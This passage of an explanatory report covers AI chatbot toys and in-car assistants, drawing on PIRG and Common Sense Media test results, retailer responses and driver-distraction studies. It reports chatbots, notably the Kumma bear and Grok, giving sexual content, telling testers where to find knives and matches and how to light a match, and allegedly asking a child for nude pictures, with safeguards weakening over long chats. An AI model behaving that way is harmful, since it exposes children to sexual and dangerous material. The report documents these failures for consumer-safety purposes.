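Switching on children's mode might not have helped Nasser, because the mode often fails, according to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. With the mode on, Grok still gave answers that included sexual or violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. To sign up, users only had to type in a birth date, which nobody checked. Common Sense Media rated Grok an unacceptable risk on seven of its eight principles and a high risk on the eighth, the use of data. It advised parents not to let anyone under 18 use the chatbot.

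The assessment covers Grok's app, its website and X. It does not mention cars or say how many tests were run, so it is unclear how often Kids Mode failed. The app's modes for children include story time and trivia, which Tesla also offers, and the two companies may well use the same instructions for them. But Common Sense Media found that the Grok account on X follows different content policies from the app and is more accepting of hate speech and conspiracy theories. If Grok behaves differently in two places that xAI runs itself, results from either are a poor substitute for testing it in the car.

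### Four toys in 2025

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has published a report on dangerous toys every year for four decades. Until recently these reports dealt mainly with hazards such as lead paint and small parts that can choke a child. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, also tested toys with chatbots inside. They bought four:

- Curio's Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12. It has no connection with xAI's Grok, and Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that may receive a child's data.
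- Miko 3, a $199 wheeled robot with a screen for a face, for ages 5 to 10.
- Kumma, FoloToy's $99 teddy bear, sold without an age range.
- Robot MINI, a $97 plastic robot, which could not hold an internet connection for long enough to be tested.

Researchers tested the toys, and no children took part. They asked about sex, drugs and violence near the start of a conversation, and again in conversations lasting 10 minutes to an hour. They also asked where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They set the user's age to 5 on the Curio and Miko toys, but Kumma had no age setting.

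Early in a conversation, all three working toys usually avoided the adult topics. Miko 3 tended to suggest asking a grown-up, and Curio's rocket said it wasn't sure and changed the subject. Kumma often gave a little information first. When asked about cocaine, for example, it said cocaine was a very harmful drug and then suggested talking about something fun.

The toys differed more in what they told users about where to find dangerous objects. Curio's rocket said only where to look for plastic bags, though Murray and colleagues note that a different Curio toy gave locations for guns, matches, knives and bleach when a friend of a *New York Times* reporter pressed it harder. Miko 3 gave locations for plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave locations for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes advised the user to ask an adult.

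Long conversations made little difference to two of the toys. Curio's rocket talked readily about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but when a researcher asked whether they would have weapons, it steered the game back to make-believe. Miko 3 hardly had long conversations, because it kept nothing from one prompt to the next unless the user said "Let's Chat". When a researcher told it his favourite colour and then asked what it was, he got no answer. This left very little conversation in which a persona could drift.

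Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher asked it to dance, it explained how players of that game taunt one another. It made the same mistake with several researchers, including when they had set the user's age to 5. A maker that tested the chatbot only with typed questions would never have found this problem.

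### The Kumma bear

Kumma was the toy that failed badly. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner picked another model on a web page. In one long conversation, a researcher discussed the cartoon character Peppa Pig and innocent things to do on a date, then mentioned having heard that "kink" was a way of showing affection. The bear explained the idea. When the researcher asked for examples, it listed several, including tying a partner up, and asked which one the researcher thought would be most fun to explore.

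In other conversations, some of them an hour long, Kumma described sexual positions, gave instructions for a beginner's knot and brought up teacher-student role play unprompted. The researchers had pressed it hardest in the most explicit exchanges, and they concede that a child would be unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. They were surprised by how readily the bear introduced sexual ideas they had not asked about.

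Kumma's tone barely changed throughout. It answered in numbered points, stressed trust and consent, compared people's tastes to styles of cooking, and finished with a friendly question. A general-purpose chatbot might reasonably talk like that to an adult who had asked. Kumma seems to have drifted from acting as a children's companion to answering like an ordinary assistant, while keeping the bear's voice.

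FoloToy's instructions may simply have been weak from the start. Its website, unlike those of some competitors, did not claim robust guardrails. But weak instructions alone would not explain why Kumma tended to change the subject early in a conversation and stopped doing so later. OpenAI had described that pattern in an August 2025 statement that Murray and colleagues quote, saying that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

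When the researchers switched Kumma to a model from Mistral, a French company, they found a different kind of failure. Asked how to light a match, the bear called the user "little buddy", gave four steps and compared the strike to "a tiny guitar strum". It added that matches were for grown-ups and offered to explain fireflies instead. The bear talked as a storytelling bear might, but its answer could still teach a small child to light a match, so a steady persona doesn't guarantee a safe toy.

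OpenAI told the researchers that nobody under 13 may use its models, and pointed them to its usage policies, which require companies building on those models to "keep minors safe". It offers these companies tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers have to use them. This left a small firm responsible for a bear's conversation with a five-year-old, and the firm may not have switched on a filter.

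After the report appeared in November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling all its AI toys. PIRG tested Kumma again for its 2026 report, and this time the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

This is encouraging because it shows that the same stuffed bear can become much safer without any change to its body. A different model, a stricter system prompt or a separate filter could each have produced the improvement. A later update could remove any of them without the owner being told, so the good result applies only to the version PIRG tested in 2026.

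### Seven toys in 2026

PIRG tested seven toys for the 2026 report, and two failed much as Kumma had. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, gave sexually explicit answers, listed ten places to look for knives in a house and explained step by step how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as 3, gave advice on sexual equipment and "safe words". It also told researchers where to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags. Daily Voice reports that both toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversations continued.

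The bunny had also failed when PIRG tested it in 2025, separately from the four toys in that November's report. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* describes the result. Alilo told NBC News that December that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later, PIRG concluded that Alilo had not done enough.

FoloToy and Alilo received the same kind of public criticism within weeks of each other. FoloToy's toy did well on the next test and Alilo's failed again, which suggests that the outcome depended more on what each company did than on the general state of the technology. Two companies are too few to establish this, and FoloToy had a strong incentive to improve because it had lost access to its model supplier.

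Miko 3 also improved. In 2025 it sometimes protested when researchers ended a conversation. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that researchers later found it less likely to do so, and that its chatbot could now be turned off entirely. The company, Miko, told Giella that PIRG's report had named it as a platform with the most consistent guardrails.

Ten months earlier, the same robot had been included in a far harsher review. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), dated January, covered Miko 3, Bondu and Grem and rated AI toys as a group an unacceptable risk. Carley (2026) reports in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children and touched on drugs, sex or risky activities.

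The two verdicts on Miko 3 are compatible. The software may have changed between January and November, and the two groups judged different things. Common Sense Media's rating covered privacy and emotional attachment as well as bad answers. The other group found Miko 3's guardrails more consistent than those of the other toys, some of which explained how to find knives.

Two other toys in PIRG's 2026 tests had privacy problems. Curio's rocket and the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet also photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in a "Minor Mode" that its maker says prevents new photos. These faults are in the device and its settings, so they would remain even if the persona were flawless.

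NBC News ran its own tests that autumn, and the most striking result came from Contixo's AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised for "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" from the age of three. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, writes that the cat described the mass killings and rapes of the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in the Second World War. It also defined gang rape. Much of this is accurate and would appear in an encyclopedia, but, as with Kumma, the model gave an adult's answer in a toy meant for children as young as three. Other toys in NBC's tests switched from English to Mandarin without warning or had trouble spelling "apple".

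### What the retailers did

Shops reacted to these findings faster than they had a year earlier. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the Contixo cat from their online stores after NBC contacted them, but Amazon, where NBC had bought it, kept offering it at first. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported on 21 November that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the products PIRG flagged. *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026) names the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny among the toys those three companies had stopped selling.

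On 23 November more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. They had counted over 50 on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499. Many of the listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. One plush bunny, listed for ages three and up, could connect to ChatGPT, which OpenAI bars children under 13 from using.

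Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that by 2 December Amazon had made good progress towards removing most of these listings. The company told PIRG that brands selling AI toys must now get its approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Walmart told Giella that it blocks children's AI toys that lack the certification it requires. eBay had not followed Amazon by 3 December. New York and California have passed temporary bans on some of these toys.

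A toy's removal from Amazon is weak evidence of how that toy behaves. Giella's list of the brands involved includes GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo, but also Miko and Curio, whose toys had mostly stayed within their limits in PIRG's 2025 tests. The removals also don't affect toys that families already own. The groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay had asked both companies to warn those families and offer refunds.

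### How often do these failures happen?

The tests show that toys on sale have given very bad answers to adult researchers, but not how often a child would hear one. The researchers chose topics likely to cause trouble, and in the worst cases they kept pushing. Common Sense Media's figure of more than a quarter is the share of bad answers to its testers' questions. A child who mostly asks for stories about dragons would presumably get a far smaller share, though nobody has measured it.

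Good results are uncertain as well, because a few days of testing can easily miss a fault that most owners would eventually meet. Chatbots' replies are partly random, so a toy can refuse a question on Monday and answer it on Tuesday, and Murray and colleagues describe their own results as simply a sample. Suppose a toy has a 1 in 300 chance of going badly wrong in each conversation, independent of the others. A tester who had 50 conversations with it would have about an 85% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A child who talked to it once a day for a year would have about a 70% chance of at least one bad conversation.

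Reports from families are likely to miss many failures too. Small children often play with a talking toy alone, and may not realise that an answer was strange or be able to repeat it. The Toronto case became public because the child's mother was in the car and was a journalist, who filmed a follow-up and posted it to an audience of millions. Another parent might have switched Grok off and told nobody. But a story about a car asking a boy for nude pictures spreads quickly whether or not anyone can confirm it, so the number of news reports can understate or overstate how common these failures are.

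The harm in these cases was exposure to sexual, frightening or dangerous material. None of them involved a car crash or a physical injury, and the people the toys told where to find knives and matches were researchers. Murray and colleagues mention a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. The suit concerns the chatbot itself rather than a physical product, but it also involves safeguards that weakened over long conversations.

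Measuring the real failure rate would require a random sample of ordinary conversations. Only the device makers and model suppliers could draw one, and for toys it would mean keeping recordings or transcripts of children talking at home, which many parents would not want. As an easier first step, testers could publish how many conversations they held with each toy, how long each one lasted and how many went wrong. They could also include some conversations in which the tester plays the way a child does.

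## Does talking to a chatbot distract a driver?

Talking to a chatbot could take a driver's eyes off the road (visual distraction), her hands off the wheel (manual distraction) or her mind off the driving (cognitive distraction). Cognitive distraction is the main worry with a built-in assistant, because speech leaves the eyes and hands mostly free. A camera in the cabin can record where she looks and what her hands do, but not what she is thinking about.

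Cognitive load is the mental effort a task takes. Driving on an empty, familiar road takes little effort and leaves plenty of attention for conversation, but joining a motorway in heavy rain may take nearly all of a driver's attention. A driver deep in conversation when the car ahead brakes may react late, even if she is looking straight at it.

On the best evidence so far, an ordinary conversation with a chatbot puts about as much mental load on a driver as a hands-free phone call. Researchers have argued for years about how dangerous those calls are. Nobody seems to have tested a chatbot that turns hostile or obscene during a drive.

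### Gemini Live on Maryland roads

*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Gemini Live, the voice version of Google's chatbot, on public roads around Bowie, Maryland. Google paid for the study and employs two of the five researchers. The other three work for Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The researchers recruited 32 drivers to get a balanced group of 24, with three women and three men in each of four age bands from 18 to 60. They excluded six for reasons that included poor driving, leaving early and equipment failure, so the abstract's statement that 32 drivers completed the tasks seems to be a mistake.

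Each participant drove a Chevrolet Trailblazer for about 72 minutes along a fixed route. The route avoided highways and had few traffic lights and a speed limit of 45 mph at most. The drivers wore glasses that tracked where they looked.

The researchers measured cognitive load with the Detection Response Task, a standard method. A device on the driver's collarbone vibrates every three to five seconds, and she presses a switch on her finger as soon as she feels it. As her mental load rises, she responds later or misses the vibration altogether. A press counted as a hit only if it came between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the vibration started.

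The drivers did this during five tasks. The easiest was following directions on the car's screen with the spoken directions turned off, and they kept doing this during the other four. They made hands-free calls of about a minute and a half to an experimenter. They also had short exchanges with Gemini (one question and one answer) and longer conversations with it, averaging just over two minutes. In the hardest task, a memory test, an experimenter read out an equation such as "6/3 + 1 = 3", and the driver said whether it was true and then heard a word to remember. After two to five rounds, the driver had to repeat the words in order.

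| Task | Vibrations missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen | Average look at the road between glances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the map | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 9.8 s |
| Short chatbot exchange | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 3.9 s |
| Longer chatbot conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 7.4 s |
| Memory test | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 19.1 s |

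Talking to Gemini or to a person therefore raised the miss rate by about half compared with following the map. The rate did not rise as conversations went on, at least up to 14 turns or six minutes, after which the researchers had too little data. The test measures how much attention a driver has left over. A driver who misses four vibrations in ten would miss fewer than four brake lights in ten, because brake lights are conspicuous and she is watching for them.

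The drivers hardly noticed the extra load, and a driver who doesn't notice it has little reason to stop talking. The median rating for the mental effort of using Gemini was 1 out of 5, the same as for following the map. Monk and colleagues write that the ratings generally matched the objective measures, but on this point they did not.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, recommends that no glance away from the road last more than two seconds when a driver uses a screen built into the car. At 45 mph, a car covers about 40 metres in that time. The average glance stayed far below two seconds in every task, but a low average doesn't rule out a few long glances, which the limit is meant to prevent.

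NHTSA also recommends that at least 85% of drivers be able to complete a whole task with no more than 12 seconds of looking away from the road. Only the short chatbot exchanges met this criterion. Drivers looked away for an average of 10.1 seconds during the longer conversations, but too many of them exceeded 12. Monk and colleagues argue that the total matters less when a driver looks at the road for a long time between glances, and they cite research suggesting that six seconds is enough to rebuild a picture of the traffic. The longer conversations met this six-second standard, but the short exchanges did not.

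The short exchanges probably did badly because drivers had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini and could tap again to stop it, all within about 35 seconds. A spoken wake phrase, such as Tesla's "Hey Grok", would remove some of those taps.

### Does the study show that chatbots are safe for drivers?

Monk and colleagues conclude that Gemini's demands on drivers are comparable to those of "established, low-risk hands-free benchmarks" and that the findings support its safe deployment in cars. The data support the comparison with phone calls fairly well, since the miss rates are almost identical and the study was precise enough that it would probably have detected a difference of ten percentage points.

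The evidence that chatbots load drivers less than the memory test is weaker. Drivers missed 44.5% of the vibrations during short exchanges and 52.3% during the memory test, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for ten comparisons. Response times did not differ significantly between any of the voice tasks and the memory test, although the researchers write in their discussion that they did for calls and longer conversations. Response times are also hard to interpret because drivers missed more than a fifth of the vibrations in every task. The researchers acknowledge that the Detection Response Task separates very easy tasks from very hard ones better than it separates those in between.

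The participants were also unusually well prepared. All of them used a voice assistant at least three times a week, and they practised every task, first while parked and then on the road. They drove on quiet roads and talked about topics they chose themselves or that the experimenters suggested. A first-time user on a busy motorway might do worse. But the study may overstate the load in one respect, because the drivers had to talk when the experimenters told them to, while someone driving home can wait for a red light.

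Google helped plan the study and decide to submit it for publication. Two of the researchers were Google employees, and one of them, Gregory Fitch, had led one of the earlier studies that Monk and colleagues cite to show that hands-free calls are low-risk. An independent team should repeat the measurements before anyone treats the matter as settled, though these ties don't make them wrong.

### Steadier driving with ChatGPT

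In a simulator experiment, Bond and colleagues at Virginia Tech found evidence against their expectation that a talkative agent would distract drivers. Forty drivers, with an average age of 24, each took three drives of about 15 minutes. On one drive, the car was silent. On another, an agent spoke only scripted lines of sympathy after each of four hazards, such as a child stepping into the road or a car cutting in. On the third, drivers could also start a conversation with an agent built on ChatGPT by saying "Hey, CARA". A hidden operator played the same lines of sympathy on both drives with an agent, so the main difference between them was the free conversation.

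Drivers' lane position varied about a sixth less with the ChatGPT agent than on either of the other drives. They also accelerated and braked more evenly. Of the 39 drivers whose preferences the researchers could count, 25 liked this agent best, even though it handled about 35% of requests inadequately.

One possible explanation is that the drivers chose when to talk. The agent stayed silent between hazards until someone called it, so people could save their questions for easy stretches, and a few never spoke to it. Conversation may also have kept them alert on the dull routes, which had no turns. Bond and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a verbal task improved lane-keeping late in a tiring drive of 80 to 90 minutes. Novelty may also have played a part, because none of the participants had used ChatGPT by voice in a car before.

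The steadier driving may not have been safer. *Touchscreens in Motion* (Shen, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an on-road experiment in which drivers doing mental arithmetic looked mostly at the centre of the road, neglected their mirrors and the edges of junctions, and braked hard more often. A driver who stares straight ahead might hold her lane well and still fail to notice a cyclist. The Virginia Tech researchers recorded speed, steering and lane position, but not how quickly people reacted to the hazards, so their results can't rule this out.

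The agent was also friendly by design. A few drivers tested how far they could change it, and one asked whether it could be "less positive". A driver loses the control over timing that may have produced the good result if a chatbot starts conversations itself or keeps pressing for an answer.

### Slower reactions, but no more crashes

The claim that talking to a chatbot is as safe as a hands-free call is reassuring only if hands-free calls are safe. Two kinds of research have given different answers on whether they are.

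Since at least 2001, the psychologist David Strayer and others have run experiments in which people hold a conversation while driving, often in a simulator. Monk and colleagues summarise the results, including a 2018 review that pooled many such experiments. Drivers who are talking react more slowly to hazards and notice less at the edge of their vision. Speaking interferes more than listening, and difficult conversations reduce what drivers notice at the edge of their vision even further. The review found that talking on the phone and talking to a passenger impaired driving by similar amounts.

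In naturalistic studies, researchers fit cars with cameras and sensors, record everyday trips, and compare what drivers were doing just before a crash or near-crash with what they do the rest of the time. Looking at or handling a phone clearly raises the risk in these studies, but several large ones have found no increase for hands-free conversation.

Researchers who favor naturalistic studies usually explain why their results differ from experiments by saying that drivers compensate. They slow down, leave a larger gap to the car in front, and stop talking when they have to merge or turn. Strayer himself has noted that drivers may adjust in these ways. In an experiment, drivers may have to keep talking, so the harm looks worse than it is on the road. Conversation may even help on long, monotonous drives by keeping people awake.

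People who trust the experiments more can reply that video misses much of the problem. Shen and colleagues point out that mental load is an internal state, and a recording of a driver with her eyes on the road shows very little of it. Serious crashes are also rare, so the studies also count near-crashes. But a driver who reacts half a second late usually has neither, so the recording contains no event to count.

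Eye-tracking alone can make the drivers under the most mental load look the most attentive. In the table above, drivers missed the most vibrations during the memory test, yet they also took the shortest glances at the screen and looked at the road for the longest stretches, 19 seconds on average.

Both sets of findings could be correct. Conversation may slow reactions at any given moment but add little to the number of crashes, because drivers mostly talk when it is safe to. A chatbot's safety would then depend largely on whether it lets drivers wait for those moments. Human passengers often help with this. Bond and colleagues describe a 2008 simulator study by Drews, Pasupathi and Strayer in which drivers made fewer errors when talking to a passenger than when using a hands-free phone. The passengers could see the road, and they paused or changed the subject when the driving became difficult.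 The 2018 review found no such advantage on average, but it is plausible that passengers help in this way.

Most chatbots can't do the same, because they don't receive information about the traffic. During the Maryland study, a student driver stopped abruptly in front of the test car, and the experimenter paused the Gemini and phone tasks until the participant felt ready to continue. Without an experimenter in the car, Gemini would presumably have continued its answer.

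A chatbot could also lead drivers to talk for longer, since a friend eventually hangs up but Grok is available for the whole commute. If talking carries a small risk per minute, too small for naturalistic studies to detect, talking for several times as many minutes would increase the total risk.

### Is speech better than a touchscreen?

The strongest argument for chatbots in cars is that they can replace touchscreens, which are worse. In many new cars, drivers have to use a touchscreen to set a destination or change the temperature. Shen and colleagues, from the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute, measured how using a touchscreen affects driving. Sixteen people drove a simulator on a simple city route without other traffic while tapping targets on a 12-inch tablet beside the wheel. In some runs they also did a memory task, repeating numbers they had heard a few seconds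 earlier.

According to the University of Washington's *Drivers struggle to multitask when using dashboard touch screens, study finds* (2025), drivers using the screen drifted from side to side 42% more often. The screen did worsen steering, but by much less than that. The paper measured drivers' distance from the centre of the road, not how often they drifted, and the average rose by about 14%, from 0.355 to 0.406 metres. The 42% figure matches the increase in the standard deviation (the spread of results between drivers), which rose from 0.086 to 0.122 metres.

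The drivers' glances are more worrying, because looks away from the road lasted 1.2 seconds on average and 16% exceeded NHTSA's two-second limit. Drivers took about twice as long to tap a target as people who weren't driving. Larger targets did not help much, because drivers often moved a hand towards the screen before looking at it and then had to search for the right spot.

The added memory task did not measurably worsen steering or control of the accelerator. Instead, drivers tapped more slowly and shortened their glances to 0.9 seconds. These results do not show that mental load is harmless, because the researchers had told participants to put driving first and there were no other cars or pedestrians to avoid.

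The drivers in Maryland looked at the screen for 0.6 to 0.7 seconds at a time when they talked to Gemini, about half as long as the touchscreen users in the simulator. The comparison is rough because the tasks and settings differed, and Shen and colleagues did not test speech. But it is consistent with older studies, cited by Monk and colleagues, that compared the two kinds of control directly. In these, voice control reduced the time drivers spent looking away from the road, though in one it did not consistently reduce mental load.

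Speaking is probably safer than tapping for a driver who needs to change her destination. The same applies to adjusting the climate in a Tesla, which Grok can do in place of the screen. But the benefit disappears when the chatbot fails and the driver has to use the screen anyway, and the Virginia Tech agent failed about a third of the time. Much of what people say to a chatbot also doesn't replace a task on the screen. Of the 251 remarks and requests that the Virginia Tech researchers sorted by topic, only 10 asked the car to do something, such as play music or turn on the air conditioning. The largest group, 98, were general questions, such as which degree an astronaut needs, and a driver who didn't ask them would be sitting in silence or listening to the radio.

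### What an unstable persona might add

The chatbots in these studies were all polite. Farah Nasser was driving three children home in Toronto when Grok allegedly asked her son for nude pictures. A parent in that position may want to turn round to see a child's face, ask what the chatbot just said, argue with it, or find the control that shuts it off. Finding that control on a touchscreen can require the searching glances that Shen and colleagues measured. A disturbing remark from a chatbot can therefore take a driver's eyes and hands, as well as her mind, off driving. Nasser waited until she reached her garage before questioning Grok, which is the kind of self-restraint that researchers describe in naturalistic studies, but not every driver will manage it.

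Surprise would probably matter most in the first few seconds. The driver has not chosen that moment for a difficult conversation and can't plan around the remark as she can around a phone call, so it may come while she is merging. Bond and colleagues warn that ordinary mistakes, such as an invented hazard warning or a mispronounced road name, could also briefly draw attention from the road.

An argument would last longer. It makes the driver speak more and think harder about what to say, and both increased interference in the older experiments. Grok's "Argumentative" mode is designed to argue, so this would happen without any drift in its persona. Even if two adults in a car enjoy the argument, it may still add to the driver's mental load, and the driver may not feel it, going by the ratings in Maryland.

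The evidence on how anger affects driving is mixed. *Exploring Empathy for Emotion-Aware Vehicles* summarises recent research in which anger, fear and sadness led to riskier driving, such as speeding and abrupt braking, especially among younger drivers. Bond and colleagues cite work from 2014 that found no consistent link between particular emotions and driving performance. They also describe a small brain-imaging study in which speech that mirrored drivers' anger seemed to make them more alert. A rude chatbot might therefore make a drowsy driver more alert, but there are safer ways to do this.

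### Nass's experiment with happy and sad voices

The closest thing to a test of persona and driving is *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2005). To set the mood of 40 adults, the researchers showed half of them five minutes of cheerful film clips and the other half sad or disturbing ones. Everyone then drove the same course in a PlayStation 2 racing game, using a steering wheel and pedals, while a recorded woman's voice that introduced itself as Chris, their "Virtual Passenger", spoke to them.

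Chris made the same 36 remarks to everyone along the way, such as asking whether the lanes were a little too narrow. Half of each group heard them in an energetic, happy voice and half in a subdued, sad one.

Drivers whose mood matched the voice had fewer than half as many accidents as those whose mood did not. Upset drivers did better with the subdued voice, and happy drivers did better with the energetic one. Matched drivers also talked back to Chris more, so in this case more conversation went with fewer accidents. Jonsson and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to attend to a voice that matches their own emotion.

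That is a very large effect for a change in tone, and there are good reasons to doubt its size. Each combination of mood and voice had only about ten drivers, and they were playing a game, where people crash far more often than in real cars. The paper reports the accident result as significant at the usual 5% level, but the statistic it gives, F(1,36) = 4.10, is just below the required 4.11. On a test of attention, in which drivers had to honk when they heard a horn, the advantage of matching voice to mood was not significant.

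If the effect is real, both unstable and perfectly stable personas could do harm. A chatbot that suddenly changes from warm to hostile will probably stop matching its driver's mood, and one that stays cheerful all day will fail to match her whenever she is upset. Jonsson and colleagues recommend a voice that adapts slowly to the driver's mood. They warn that a voice that changed emotion too quickly would increase cognitive load and strike people as "psychotic", which is the closest description of an unstable chatbot in this research. They did not test this, since each driver heard only one voice.

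### Later experiments on voice and personality

More recent experiments also found that a voice's manner affects drivers, though they tested much milder differences than the one between a helpful assistant and an abusive one. In *Driving with voices* (2025), 84 people in a simulator heard spoken reminders in several speech styles and pitches. A style called "Frozen" caused more stress and a higher mental load when combined with an alto pitch. In *The Impact of Verbalized AI on Human Cognition and Decision-Making* (Lunina, Choi and Pee, 2025), 100 students drove in a simulation, and the type of voice changed how fast they responded and how well they drove, partly through confusion and mental effort. An unexpected persona could plausibly increase both confusion and effort.

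*In-vehicle multi-personality voice interaction* (2025) comes closest to addressing persona stability, because it compares an assistant whose personality changed with one whose personality stayed fixed. The 32 participants found the changing assistant more pleasant, stimulating and novel, but less clear, efficient and dependable. The researchers designed the changes to be agreeable and tested them in a self-driving scenario, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes would have affected anyone's driving.

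Annoyance alone may not make people drive badly. In *Driving with a Speech Interaction System*, Jonsson and Dahlbäck had 30 Swedish students follow a navigation voice that used assertive phrases such as "You should definitely turn right". Students with dominant personalities rated the voice about twice as annoying as submissive ones did (5.7 against 2.8 on a ten-point scale) and said they were more likely to turn it off. But the two groups had about the same number of accidents, averaging 3.5 and 3.1. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, and it tested a bossy navigator, which is much less upsetting than a chatbot that makes sexual remarks to a child.

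A voice's effect on driving may also depend on what it criticises. Jonsson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which a car's voice told people that they were driving badly. The voice clearly helped only when it blamed the road conditions rather than the driver. A chatbot with a persona like Grok's "Unhinged" might well mock someone's driving, and this result suggests that the mockery would not improve it.

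Testing an unstable persona directly would not be difficult. Researchers could have people talk to a chatbot while driving in a simulator and switch its system prompt partway through, so that it became insulting just before a car pulled out. They could compare these drivers' braking times with those of drivers whose chatbot stayed polite and drivers who heard an equally surprising but harmless remark. The last group would help separate the effect of hostility from that of surprise. A version with a child in the back seat would be harder to run ethically, though an actor or a recording could stand in for the child.

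Even with such results, researchers would have no official limit to compare them with. NHTSA planned three sets of guidelines on distraction, for built-in screens, for phones and other portable devices, and for voice systems. Monk and colleagues, writing in January 2026, note that it had not yet published the voice guidelines, so they judged a conversation by the limits written for screens. Those limits apply to how long a driver looks away from the road, so a chatbot could insult a driver throughout the journey and still meet them if she kept her eyes on the road.

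## Does a humanlike voice lead people to trust a device too much?

A humanlike voice seems to make people trust a machine somewhat more, at least in a first short encounter, even though the voice doesn't make it any better at its job. Whether that is too much trust depends on how reliable the machine is. Drivers may ask the same chatbot about a restaurant, a warning light and what the car can do by itself, and its answers may be more reliable on some of these than on others.

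*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. A driver with calibrated trust might let lane-keeping software steer on a clear motorway and take over at roadworks, where the markings are confusing. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, as when a driver reads her email because she wrongly assumes that the car will stop for any obstacle. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of the machine's abilities. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) gives the example of drivers who keep control even though the automation could drive more safely and efficiently.

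Lee and See also discuss functional specificity, the degree to which people judge each part of a system separately. Someone with low specificity trusts or distrusts the whole system. This matters for built-in assistants such as Grok in Tesla cars. Grok is separate from Tesla's driving software, so a driver who finds Grok clever has learned nothing about how well the car brakes.

### Social reflexes and beliefs about machines

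A voice might affect trust in a machine because, as Reeves and Nass argue in *The Media Equation*, people automatically treat computers as they treat other people. For most of human history, only people talked, and the brain has not had time to evolve an exception for computers. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) calls these responses mindless because people apply social rules and even gender stereotypes to a computer without thinking about what it is.

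Some of the best-known evidence for this theory comes from a 1994 experiment with only ten people in each group. People who had used a computer tutor rated it more favourably when they answered the questions on the same computer (5.6) than on an identical one in another room (4.5), seemingly out of politeness. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7.

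Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to machines only while the technology is new. If so, the effect might wear off during the years a family owns a car. But her participants used a plain desktop computer that had no voice and never called itself "I", so the result may not apply to a talking car. She also points out that participants may have been polite to both computers in the study because they assumed the two shared data.

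The other explanation, which researchers call the machine heuristic, is that people rely on general beliefs about machines, such as that they are objective, accurate and unemotional. In an interview, *Minding the source* (Lee and Lin, 2025), the media psychologist Eun-Ju Lee explains why the two explanations conflict. People who aren't thinking hard should rely most on rules of thumb, and so should treat machines differently from humans, but according to Reeves and Nass they should treat the two the same. Lee proposes that people apply their beliefs about machines when something violates their expectations, but acknowledges that researchers still have to test this.

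Recent results don't settle the matter. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) found that beliefs about machines shaped people's perceptions, but that whether the source was a human or an AI made no systematic difference to their evaluations. A driver may also respond to a friendly voice as she would to a friendly person while assuming that a computer's facts are right.

### A self-driving car called Iris

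In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested whether a name and a voice increase trust in a car. They randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars in a driving simulator. The first was ordinary. The second could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third drove the same way but had a female identity, the name Iris and a recorded human voice that spoke nearly the same script.

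Each participant drove two courses of about six minutes each. During the second, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash designed to be almost unavoidable. The researchers recorded how much each participant's heart rate rose, and 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled they looked. The researchers treated a calm reaction as a sign of trust and combined it with answers to a questionnaire.

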